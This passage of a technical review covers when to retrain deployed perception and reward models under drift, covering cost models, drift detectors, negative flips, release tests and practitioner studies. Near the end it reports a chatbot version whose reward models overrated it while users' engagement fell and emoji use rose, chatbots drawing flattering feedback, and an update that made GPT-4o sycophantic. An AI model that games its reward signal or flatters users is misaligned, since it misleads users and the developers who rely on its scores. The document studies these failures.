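The ratio $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If a period is a month and $\alpha = 0.04$, one retraining costs as much as wrong predictions on 4 per cent of a month's inputs.

### How long to wait

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.04 and that the error rate grows by 0.5 percentage points in each month after training. A developer who retrains every $m$ months pays $0.04/m$ a month for retraining. The extra error is zero in the first month, 0.005 in the second and so on, which averages $0.0025(m-1)$. The average monthly cost of drift and retraining is therefore

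$$\frac{0.04}{m} + 0.0025\,(m-1).$$

This is lowest at four months, where it is 0.0175. Monthly retraining costs 0.040 and yearly retraining about 0.031.

If the error grows by $g$ a month, the best interval is $\sqrt{2\alpha/g}$, so a fourfold rise in the cost of retraining only doubles the interval. The total cost also changes little near the best interval. Any interval from three to six months costs at most 10 per cent more than the best one, which helps because developers can seldom estimate $\alpha$ precisely.

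Regol and colleagues prove that the best plan never has more than $T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings, where $L$ is the most that training on one more period of data can change the error rate. With $L = 0.005$ and a horizon of 12 months, if $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.6, this limit falls below one and rules out retraining. In the example, a single retraining halfway through the year stops being worthwhile when $\alpha$ reaches about 0.2, so the limit is valid but loose.

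A schedule does worst when a sudden change arrives just after a retraining. Suppose a supplier replaces a camera the next day and the error rate jumps by 10 points. Under a four-month schedule, the extra errors total 0.40, equivalent to ten retrainings at 0.04 each. With an alarm that led to a new model within a month, the total would be 0.14, made up of 0.10 for errors and 0.04 for the retraining. The 0.26 saved would cover six false alarms. If the camera changes halfway between two scheduled retrainings, though, the schedule's total is 0.20, and one false alarm would use up most of the saving.

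Scheduled retraining can also happen too early. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) notes that this wastes computing, validation and governance work, and disrupts users. For Bayesian models, it suggests monitoring the gap between the deployed model and a shadow version that keeps learning.

### Three kinds of trigger

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a drift detector that Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. Engineers usually apply it to a stream of errors, with 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part of $n_0$ results and a newer part of $n_1$. If the two average error rates differ by more than

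$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}},$$

it discards the older results and signals a change. A smaller $\delta$ means fewer false alarms. While nothing changes, the window grows and the test becomes more sensitive.

With $\delta = 0.002$ and 1,000 results in each part, the threshold is about 12 percentage points. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent would require nearly 7,000 results in each part, or about 2,500 in versions that also use the variance of the errors. The betting test described earlier needed about 145 labels to detect the same rise, but it used a looser false-alarm limit and compared the errors with a fixed acceptable rate instead of an estimated one.

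ADWIN doesn't take the cost of retraining into account, or whether retraining would help. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* tries to do both by estimating a staleness cost. For an unlabelled input $u$, it averages the model's losses on labelled data $D$, giving more weight to examples that resemble $u$:

$$\psi(u, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} s(u,x)\,\ell(f;x,y).$$

Here $s$ measures similarity and $\ell$ is the loss of the current model $f$. The method sums $\psi$ over all recent inputs twice, first with recent labelled data and then with the model's training data, and subtracts the second sum from the first. If labels change only for snowy scenes and the fleet drives where it never snows, the staleness cost stays low.

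The subtraction matters when the inputs shift towards cases that the model has always handled badly. Suppose a fleet starts to encounter more fog, but the labelled data haven't changed. Errors rise, but retraining on the same data would produce much the same model, and the difference between the two sums is zero. The subtraction works less well if the model has memorised its training data, because its losses on that data are unrealistically small.

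The method has three versions. The first retrains when the staleness cost exceeds a threshold, the second when the total staleness cost since the last retraining exceeds a threshold, and the third at a fixed interval. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data.

Regol and colleagues forecast error rates instead. They start with a few models trained at different times and each model's error rate on each period's data. They fit a linear regression to these error rates, using the dates of the training and test data, the gap between those dates and measures of the shift as inputs. The regression then forecasts error rates for the current model and for models not yet trained. At each period, the method estimates the future cost of retraining now and of waiting. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it chooses the option with the lower 95th-percentile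 cost.

### What happened when retraining became expensive

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* compared these rules on Australian electricity price data, over 100 batches and a range of retraining costs. The table gives averages over that range.

| Rule | Retrainings | Accuracy | Cost above the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 20.0 | 72% | 286% |
| Fixed interval chosen on past data | 7.8 | 70% | 64% |
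| Staleness threshold | 2.4 | 68% | 8% |
| Never retrain | 0 | 64% | 17% |
| Best plan in hindsight | 2.4 | 71% | 0% |

By this measure, even never retraining did much better than following ADWIN. However, the last column uses the paper's own staleness estimate instead of real errors, which favours the rule based on that estimate. ADWIN's accuracy was 4 points higher than the staleness rule's, but it retrained eight times as often. On flight delays, the fixed interval did slightly better than the staleness threshold, perhaps because the data follow a regular cycle.

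Regol and colleagues measured real test errors on seven datasets, two of them synthetic. Their forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six, while the staleness rule was slightly ahead on flight delays. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.1293 for forecasting against 0.1298 for ADWIN on fake restaurant reviews. The largest gain was on the only image dataset, photographs of wild animals, where forecasting scored 3.05 and ADWIN 3.74, but that result comes from three trials.

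The electricity data show how each rule responds to the price of retraining. There were about eight opportunities to retrain.

| Rule | Retrainings at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Total cost | Retrainings at $\alpha = 0.9$ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Staleness threshold | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0.0 | 2.78 |
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best plan in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

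Regol and colleagues conclude that drift detectors trigger retraining far too often when retraining is expensive. ADWIN behaved the same at both costs here, so it also triggered retraining too rarely when retraining was cheap. An engineer can adjust a detector's sensitivity, but nothing in the detector indicates which setting suits a given retraining cost.

### A fixed number of retrainings

A developer may be limited to a set number of retrainings rather than charged a price for each one. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings on simulated streams of 10,000 examples, in which the right answers changed halfway through. The model was a linear classifier that stayed frozen between retrainings. The table gives its average accuracy after the change, in per cent.

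| Rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error rate above a threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Retraining at a fixed interval clearly outperformed the triggers under sudden and gradual change. The threshold rule wasted 66 to 77 per cent of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the change. ADWIN used only 30 per cent of its allowed retrainings under gradual change, because the error rate never rose sharply enough. When the right answers switched back and forth, the triggers did better than the schedule, but the threshold rule's advantage wasn't statistically significant.

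These results don't contradict those of Regol and colleagues. Dasari scores accuracy alone, so a rule gains nothing by leaving retrainings unused. The simulation also supplies every label immediately. Late labels would hurt the triggers, but they would also leave a scheduled retraining with older data.

Slow releases can disrupt a schedule too. In one setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but training and deployment took 520. The system couldn't start a retraining while another was in progress, so it skipped every second one. The same delay improved the threshold rule's accuracy under sudden change from 49 to 72 per cent, by preventing it from using up its allowed retrainings early.

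In a second set of runs, the model also learned a little from every labelled example. No retraining rule then did meaningfully better than never retraining. Few perception or reward models could work this way, because learning from every example requires a correct label soon after each prediction and leaves no chance to test each version before release.

Dasari also tried to use a card-payment dataset in which 190 of 428 input features had shifted significantly. The model's accuracy didn't fall consistently, so retraining whenever the inputs changed would have helped little.

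### From an alarm to a new model

*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger on a small fleet of robot vehicles with an automated parking service. The system monitored processor and memory use in seven backend services, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about cameras or pedestrian detection. Its three drift detectors were a running sum of deviations from the old average, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and a count of unusual combinations of values. The system raised an alarm only when all three agreed, which reduces false alarms but delays the alarm until the slowest detector responds.

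The alarm came about 600 seconds after the researchers installed a real software update. That is fast, but the update was the only drift event in the study, and they knew when it happened. For planned changes such as updates and new cameras, a developer can start collecting labels on the release date without waiting for an alarm.

A drift alarm doesn't supply the labels needed for retraining. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long the wait for labels delays a system that retrains only on data from after the change. In the default set-up, labels arrive 800 examples late, and the system needs labels for 70 per cent of a training window of 2,700 examples. It therefore can't retrain until about 2,690 examples after the change, even if the detector reacts at once. Tests on live traffic add another 3,700 examples to the delay.

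The system retrains only if a detector has signalled a change, enough labels have arrived and the model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts an engineer. With these conditions, it retrained before a real change between an eighth and a third as often as with a plain detector. However, its total performance after costs was lower on most of the streams with artificial changes.

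Caution is also needed because a broken sensor can look like drift. If a camera keeps sending the same frame, the detector's error rate rises, but training on those frames would fit it to a fault that someone should repair. Sadeghian and colleagues check each input for frozen values and abrupt changes before they allow retraining. Their system reversed some updates on the stream they designed to test this protection, but it performed worse than simply retraining.

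### What retraining can break

A model retrained only on recent data can lose accuracy in conditions that are rare in that data. If a developer retrains a pedestrian detector in September on images from the past six months, the training set may contain no snow. The detector may then become less accurate in snow, and validation on recent images may not reveal the drop until winter.

The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with new ones. After the software update, Weiß and colleagues drew 60 per cent of each training batch from new data and 40 per cent from old. The system's F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 0.52 to 0.65 on the new data and ended at 0.69 on the old. They simulated the operator's labels using known correct answers. They left comparisons with other mixtures to future work, so the result can't show how much forgetting the old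 examples prevented.

Keeping all the old data doesn't guarantee that the new model will get the old cases right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case a negative flip if the old model had it right and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such cases among all $n$ test examples:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i,\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\big].$$

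Replacing an image classifier trained on half of the ImageNet training images with one trained on all of them cut the error rate from 28.58 to 23.65 per cent. But the new model misclassified 3.98 per cent of the test images that the old one had classified correctly, as a share of the whole test set, so it must have corrected the old model's mistakes on 8.91 per cent. It therefore introduced almost one mistake for every two it corrected.

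Some of these flips would happen even without new data. When Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice on the same images from different random starting points, the error rate hardly changed, but the negative flip rate was 6.44 per cent. Starting from the old model's parameters didn't eliminate flips, and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) also reports a high rate after fine-tuning a pretrained model on old and new data together.

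Adding classes makes the problem worse. When Yan and colleagues expanded a classifier from 500 classes to 1,000, it began to misclassify 8.05 per cent of the test images from the original classes. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), added classes shrink the margins between existing ones, so a confident answer can change when a boundary moves slightly. A developer who adds electric scooters to a detector should therefore test it again on pedestrians and cyclists.

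Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60 per cent for some updates and tasks, with more flips when the overall improvement was small. The highest figures may overstate the harm, because on tasks such as summarisation any small drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. *FlipGuard* (2024) studies negative flips that occur when developers train language models on human preferences. It distinguishes them from forgetting because they can occur on the task that the update was meant to improve.

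Rates from different papers aren't always comparable. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) divide by the number of cases the old model got right instead of by all cases. Calculated that way, Yan and colleagues' 3.98 per cent becomes 5.6 per cent.

Developers can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the outputs of the old and new models, with six times the weight on examples the old model got right. In the experiment with more training images, this lowered the negative flip rate from 3.98 to 2.85 per cent but raised the error rate from 23.65 to 24.77 per cent. Staying close to the old model also preserved some of its mistakes. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced flips without raising the error rate, but the car or server would have to run all of them.

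### Release tests for a retrained model

A comparison of two average scores hides negative flips, so developers should run the old and new models on the same labelled examples and count the changes in both directions. If $n_+$ answers go from wrong to right and $n_-$ from right to wrong, Sadeghian and colleagues calculate

$$z = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{n_+ + n_-}}.$$

Examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect $z$ because they don't show which model is better. At Yan and colleagues' rates, 1,000 images would contain about 89 improvements and 40 negative flips, giving a $z$ of 4.3. Sadeghian and colleagues release the new model only if $z$ is at least 1. This standard is lenient, since a model no better than the old one would pass about 16 per cent of the time.

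A high $z$ doesn't show which cases got worse. The 40 negative flips could be parked cars at noon or pedestrians at night, so the developer also needs a limit for each important slice. An engineer can inspect all 40 images individually. Small slices can be falsely reassuring because, by the rule of three, finding no negative flips among 300 night images rules out only rates above about 1 per cent. For reward models, developers should first check that the old labels still match what people want, because otherwise some apparent negative flips will be corrections.

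After the offline tests, a canary release exposes the new model to current data. Sadeghian and colleagues first send it 20 per cent of the traffic, then all of it, while keeping the old model ready. They restore the old model if the new one is less accurate by more than a set margin, does worse than always guessing the most common class, or receives corrupted inputs. The two stages together cover about 2,100 examples in the default set-up. If 1 per cent of images show fog, only about 21 of those examples would be foggy, so the canary can't replace a test on a dedicated fog slice.

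In their experiments, removing the canary improved total performance on 11 of 13 data streams when the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for a single wrong prediction. When the retraining penalty was higher, the full system beat a detector-triggered rule, a fixed schedule and never retraining on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. This measure gives every error the same weight, but a developer who considers one missed pedestrian worse than thousands of false alarms could reasonably accept the delay.

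Another option is to keep both models and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested signals that might identify those cases in language models, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the models helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every update, so a developer would have to test the signals again each time.

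### When a model changes its own data

A deployed model can influence the data that its developer later uses to retrain it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, show when repeated retraining settles down despite this influence. Their condition depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or data change, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If

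$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

retraining to the lowest loss on each new distribution leads to a single stable model. After each retraining, the model's distance from the stable one is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times what it was before.

For example, suppose an app predicts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. If the app predicts $p$ minutes, the trip takes $40 - 0.5p$ minutes on average. A first prediction of 20 leads to trips of 30 minutes, so the retrained model predicts 30. Trips then take 25 minutes, and with further retraining the predictions approach 26.7. With squared error, $\gamma$ equals $\beta$, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$, and here $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If drivers reacted more strongly and trips took $60 - 1.5p$ minutes, the predictions would go from 20 to 30, 15 and 37.5, and the swings would keep growing.

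A pedestrian detector has almost no effect on fog, so $\varepsilon$ is close to zero for that kind of drift. For a reward model, as explained earlier, $\varepsilon$ can be very large. The theorem also assumes a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have, so a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee that retraining them will converge.

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it helps to produce, but a different model might have a lower loss on the data it would produce. In the travel-time example, journeys may become less predictable as traffic increases. A model that slightly overstated the travel time would then keep some drivers away and could make smaller errors overall. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the best one when $\varepsilon$ is small relative to $\gamma$.

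The loss can also leave out important errors. Suppose annotators check only the boxes that a pedestrian detector draws. Pedestrians it misses in fog never enter the training data, so the retrained detector misses them too. Retraining has settled, and the error rate on the labelled boxes may be very low. To find the missed pedestrians, annotators would have to label a random sample of whole frames, including frames where the detector drew no box.

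## What developers and engineers report from running systems

Developers' accounts cover conditions that simulated experiments leave out, such as real annotators, late labels and release dates. But because these accounts seldom include a comparison group, many of the benefits that developers report are unmeasured.

### Weekly comparisons at Anthropic and Meta

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week. The team trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers talk to it and choose between its answers, and trained new models on the old and new comparisons. The reward models were less reliable at high scores, where the team had few comparisons, and a policy trained to score highly would produce more answers in that range for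 crowdworkers to compare. Because training also makes a policy's answers less varied, the crowdworkers talked to several versions at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the updated policy to one trained only on the original comparisons, but the updated policy also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison, limited to helpfulness. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 original comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from three stages of the project, including the weekly updates. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Newer comparisons helped even when the amount of data stayed the same, though the experiment doesn't show that a week is the right interval between updates.

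Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of openly released language models, with more than a million in total. Meta said it used weekly batches because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy changes. The paper doesn't support this with accuracy figures for a reward model that went without new comparisons.

Both developers tested their reward models on held-out pairs of answers from successive stages. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74 per cent of pairs from the first stage, 70 per cent from the second and 67 per cent from the weekly updates. Bai and colleagues attribute the fall to the answers improving, which made them harder to tell apart. The Llama 2 results make this plausible, since Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 per cent of pairs in which they found one answer significantly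 better, but on only 54.7 per cent where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

The average can therefore fall even if the reward model remains equally accurate at every level of difficulty. Suppose a batch contains 30 per cent of pairs rated "significantly better", 30 per cent "better", 20 per cent "slightly better" and 20 per cent "negligibly better". At Meta's accuracy for each level, the average is 67.6 per cent. If the policy improves and the shares become 10, 20, 35 and 35 per cent, the average falls to 62.0 per cent. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch, which gives a margin of about ±3 points, so it could detect this fall but would need the annotators' strength ratings to explain it.

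A second reward model can help detect overoptimisation without new labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and then trained a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This check can't reveal a weakness that both halves share. Meta used a more independent second model, trained on public comparison datasets, and saw no divergence. Meta suggested that frequent updates might be the reason, but didn't test this.

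Meta also had annotators compare answers from the old and new policies in the next weekly batch, so it could check for a decline without paying for extra comparisons. The third version of the policy, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhymes. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures.

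### Reward models that went stale within a month

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the missing measurements. It describes 15 versions of a Meta language model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta deployed eight versions in about nine months. In each cycle, the team sampled recent conversations, had annotators compare answers, retrained the reward models on all the comparisons so far and then trained a new policy.

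The table shows the percentage accuracy of four successive reward models on comparisons from four dates in 2024. Each model's training data included every batch up to the date in its name. Annotators judged answers to recorded conversations.

| Reward model | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
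| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model was right on 72.5 per cent of pairs from its latest batch, but on only 57.2 per cent of those collected 25 days later, where guessing would give 50. The December model did about equally well on all four batches, so harder pairs can't explain the drop. When annotators judged answers during their own live conversations with the characters, reward models scored between 50.0 and 54.6 per cent on later batches.

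The September model was no worse in December than in October, so the loss didn't build up gradually. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preference patterns. The policy, the users' conversations and the product's features all changed between batches, while the annotation guidelines stayed nearly the same, so the results in the table don't distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. The high scores on familiar batches may be slightly inflated if training and test pairs share characters or annotators, as frames from one drive show the same street.

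Pooling preserved accuracy on the old batches, consistent with the simulated results on repeated RLHF. The age of the prompts also mattered. In a test on live users, a policy trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6 per cent more engagement depth than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all.

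Nie and colleagues also show how a noisy validation set can hide an improvement. They trained a reward model on pairs for which three annotators agreed. When they tested it against one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair, its accuracy was 59.0 per cent, the same as before training. On pairs with unanimous labels, its accuracy rose from 66.8 to 70.9 per cent. Multiple judgements therefore seem more valuable in the validation set than in the training set, where single labels worked about as well.

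### A version that scored too well

Before each release, Meta calculated how often its reward models scored the new policy's answers above the old one's. The rate was usually 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. For version 12, it was 70.7 per cent on users' conversations but only 43.7 per cent on internal ones. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent, and engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the product, hardly changed. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

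Meta responded by setting a 65 per cent ceiling on the reward models' preference and treating a large gap between the two kinds of conversation as a warning. The next three versions stayed below the ceiling, and engagement rose again. Nie and colleagues regard this as confirmation, but the team had also changed the annotation guidelines and the data to reduce emojis. The 65 per cent figure is based on one clear failure among eight releases, so it is a rule of thumb for this product.

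The live tests were slower but gave direct evidence. Each ran for seven days, typically with 10 per cent of traffic on the new model and 10 per cent on the old one. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, but engagement is a commercial measure, and people may use a chatbot more because it flatters them. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where polite and flattering phrases are common. They used such signals only to help choose training examples, not directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

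Correcting the reward model may not stop a change in the policy's style. One team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the policy was imitating earlier turns in the conversation. Developers could detect such a change by monitoring the policy's outputs directly, but not from reward scores that ignore emojis.

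### How vehicle fleets choose recordings

A fleet's cameras record far more than a manufacturer can upload or label, so software in each car saves a short recording when it detects a certain condition, called a trigger. Each type of trigger misses some events. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described such triggers in a 2021 talk at the computer-vision conference CVPR, including disagreement between the radar and the cameras.

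| Trigger | Errors it can find | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The driver brakes hard or takes control | Those that the driver noticed | A missed pedestrian who never came near the car's path |
| Two models or sensors disagree | Those that only one of them makes | Those that both make |
| The detector has low confidence | Cases close to the threshold | Confident mistakes |
| The recording matches a query for a rare object | Known weaknesses, such as people with umbrellas | Objects that nobody thought to search for |

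Engineers also use the selected recordings to update the validation set. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of 18 machine-learning engineers, quotes one who described this process for autonomous vehicles. That engineer's team had stopped relying on average scores alone and begun testing on selected scenarios, such as pedestrians, cyclists and roundabouts, and it changed the data in response to bugs that users recorded. Ten of the 18 engineers reported updating their validation sets after failures in live use. At one company, three people met weekly to review every failed prediction, and analysts then collected more examples like it.

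### Errors that no trigger selects

A trigger that selects images with low-confidence detections can't find errors that produce no such detection. Suppose a fleet records a million images, each with one pedestrian, and the detector misses 10,000 of the pedestrians. In 4,000 of those cases, it produces a box with confidence just below the threshold, and in the other 6,000 it produces no box. A low-confidence trigger might return 10,000 images, but only 4,000 would be missed pedestrians, because the rest would be images in which the low-confidence box contained only background, and the 6,000 misses with no box would not be returned.

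The developer labels these images and retrains the detector, which then misses only 400 of the 4,000 pedestrians. Misses appear to have fallen by 90 per cent on newly triggered images of the same kind. Across the fleet, they have fallen by 36 per cent, from 10,000 to 6,400, because the retraining did not reduce the 6,000 misses that set off no trigger.

Adding a random sample makes it possible to estimate the total. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the developer labels image $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the detector missed the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. With $N$ images recorded and a labelled set $S$, the estimated miss rate is

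$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{z_i}{q_i}.$$

In the example, the developer labels every triggered image, so $q_i$ is 1 for those, and a random 1 per cent of the other 990,000, so $q_i$ is 0.01 for those. The random sample contains about 60 misses, each of which counts 100 times, giving 6,000. Adding the 4,000 misses among the triggered images gives an estimate of 10,000, with a margin of about ±1,500. The formula works only if every image has some chance of selection. If the developer labels only triggered images, $q_i$ is zero for the misses that did not set off the trigger, and no reweighting can recover them.

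A purely random sample with the same number of labels, 19,900, would be about as precise but would contain only about 200 misses to learn from, compared with 4,060 in the combined set. Triggers are therefore a good way to find training examples, but the random part is needed to measure the error rate.

Reward models have the same problem when developers use their scores to choose prompts. Nie and colleagues first identified difficult prompts as those whose answers had the lowest average scores. This selected four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations, because scores aren't comparable between prompts. They then switched to prompts whose answers had widely varying scores. Using the variation cancels any constant that the reward model adds to every score for a prompt, but it would still miss a prompt whose answers all get the same undeserved high score.

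### Silent trials of a new model

Before a new detector controls anything, a manufacturer can run it beside the old one on the same images and record both outputs. Engineers call this shadow mode. As in the release tests described earlier, annotators need to label only the images on which the two models differ, which is 10,000 images if they differ on 1 per cent of a million. But the comparison can't measure either model's true error rate, because both may have missed the same pedestrians in the other 990,000.

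Shadow mode suits perception better than systems that act. A detector running silently receives the same images it would in use, at least until its output would have made the car brake or steer differently. After that, the recording shows a situation the new model might have avoided. Engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* noted a similar limit for recommender systems, whose users can't respond to suggestions they never see.

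A reward model can also score conversations silently, but this tests only how well it scores the current policy's answers. It matters most how well it scores answers from a policy trained against it. To test that, developers have to train the policy first and then show its answers to annotators or a small share of users, as Meta did.

### Retraining by convenience and ignoring alarms

The engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* retrained their models at intervals from an hour to several months, and none reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. One team retrained daily so that it wouldn't need a separate schedule for each model. Another started a new run whenever the last one finished, after three or four hours. A team can't know whether its interval is close enough to the best one without estimating how fast errors grow. Some engineers couldn't retrain on a regular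 schedule until their companies had set up teams to label new data.

Several engineers found that alarms on individual inputs and outputs went off even when the model was performing adequately. One estimated that 90 per cent of these alarms needed no immediate action and said people typically ignored most of them. Another described a tool that learned which alarms engineers had acted on and tried to suppress the rest. This reduces the workload, but the tool could also learn to hide real warnings like those engineers had wrongly ignored.

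Late labels were the most frequent data problem in the interviews. One engineer waited at least two weeks for feedback and sometimes never received it. Another had spent two to three years building a system for people to label live data. To limit the harm in the meantime, some teams kept an older or simpler model ready to replace a failing one.

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) is a later paper on 18 interviews from the same project, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. It reports that the main themes had emerged by the 16th interview, which suggests that the list of problems is fairly complete for similar engineers. But 18 interviews are too few to show how common each problem is.

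Surveys reach more people but give less detail. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, questioned 91 practitioners in 11 countries. They found that 77 per cent monitored their deployed systems, and that the usual remedy for drift was retraining. About 40 per cent needed at least three days, and sometimes more than a week, to find and fix a problem. This figure covers all kinds of fault, including slow responses and overloaded servers, so it doesn't measure how long drift takes to detect.

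Survey respondents complained more often about extra work, false alarms and the difficulty of setting thresholds than about missing labels or poor data, which made up only about 8 per cent of the monitoring difficulties reported. This seems to conflict with the interviews, but barely a third of the survey's participants answered the question about difficulties, and many of their systems were unlike those in the interviews. The respondents were mostly volunteers from LinkedIn, and just over half had three years' experience or less.

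*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 participants from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. Teams in six of the groups tracked statistics of their models' predictions and teams in five tracked the inputs, but teams in only four tracked outcomes such as sales or customer satisfaction. Those teams found it hard to link a change in the outcome to a change in the model because so much else changed at the same time. Sometimes the model's own decision also kept a team from collecting the evidence it needed, because once a model has recommended one thing, the team cannot learn how the user would have responded to another.

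These studies show that many teams rely on weaker evidence that is available immediately, because direct evidence of error arrives late or is hard to interpret. None of the studies focuses on perception or reward models.

### Legal duties on updates and monitoring

Law affects monitoring and retraining mainly by requiring documented procedures. In countries that have adopted it, UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, such as a retrained pedestrian detector, they must assess whether it affects the systems covered by the vehicle's approval, which can slow frequent retraining. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, Article 72 will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect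 and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. It doesn't apply directly to perception models in cars, which the Act leaves largely to vehicle-approval law, and it would affect a reward model only through a high-risk system that depends on the model. Neither law sets a maximum error rate for drift or a retraining interval, so developers must choose and justify their own.

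## Two case reports: Tesla's visibility warnings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Public documents describe two episodes in which a check on a widely used system failed or may have failed. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's cars fail to warn drivers when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. The regulators have alleged a defect, but the documents described here contain no finding. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release in April 2025. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

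### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to phase out radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see the road properly and alert the driver.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that Tesla dropped radar because the cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that people also drive with their eyes. The argument has some force, because software has to resolve conflicts between sensors, and a poor radar could make its decisions worse. But radar works well in fog and dust, so it could have served as an independent check on the cameras.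 Without it, the monitor has only the images themselves to determine whether they are good enough. Fleet cars also can't use disagreement between radar and cameras to select recordings, one of the triggers that Karpathy described in 2021.

This system has to warn the driver within seconds, using one car's images, so it can't average many scenes before raising an alarm, as a fleet-wide drift monitor can.

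### From four crashes to nine

On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. NHTSA identified all four from reports that manufacturers must file under a standing order on driver-assistance crashes.

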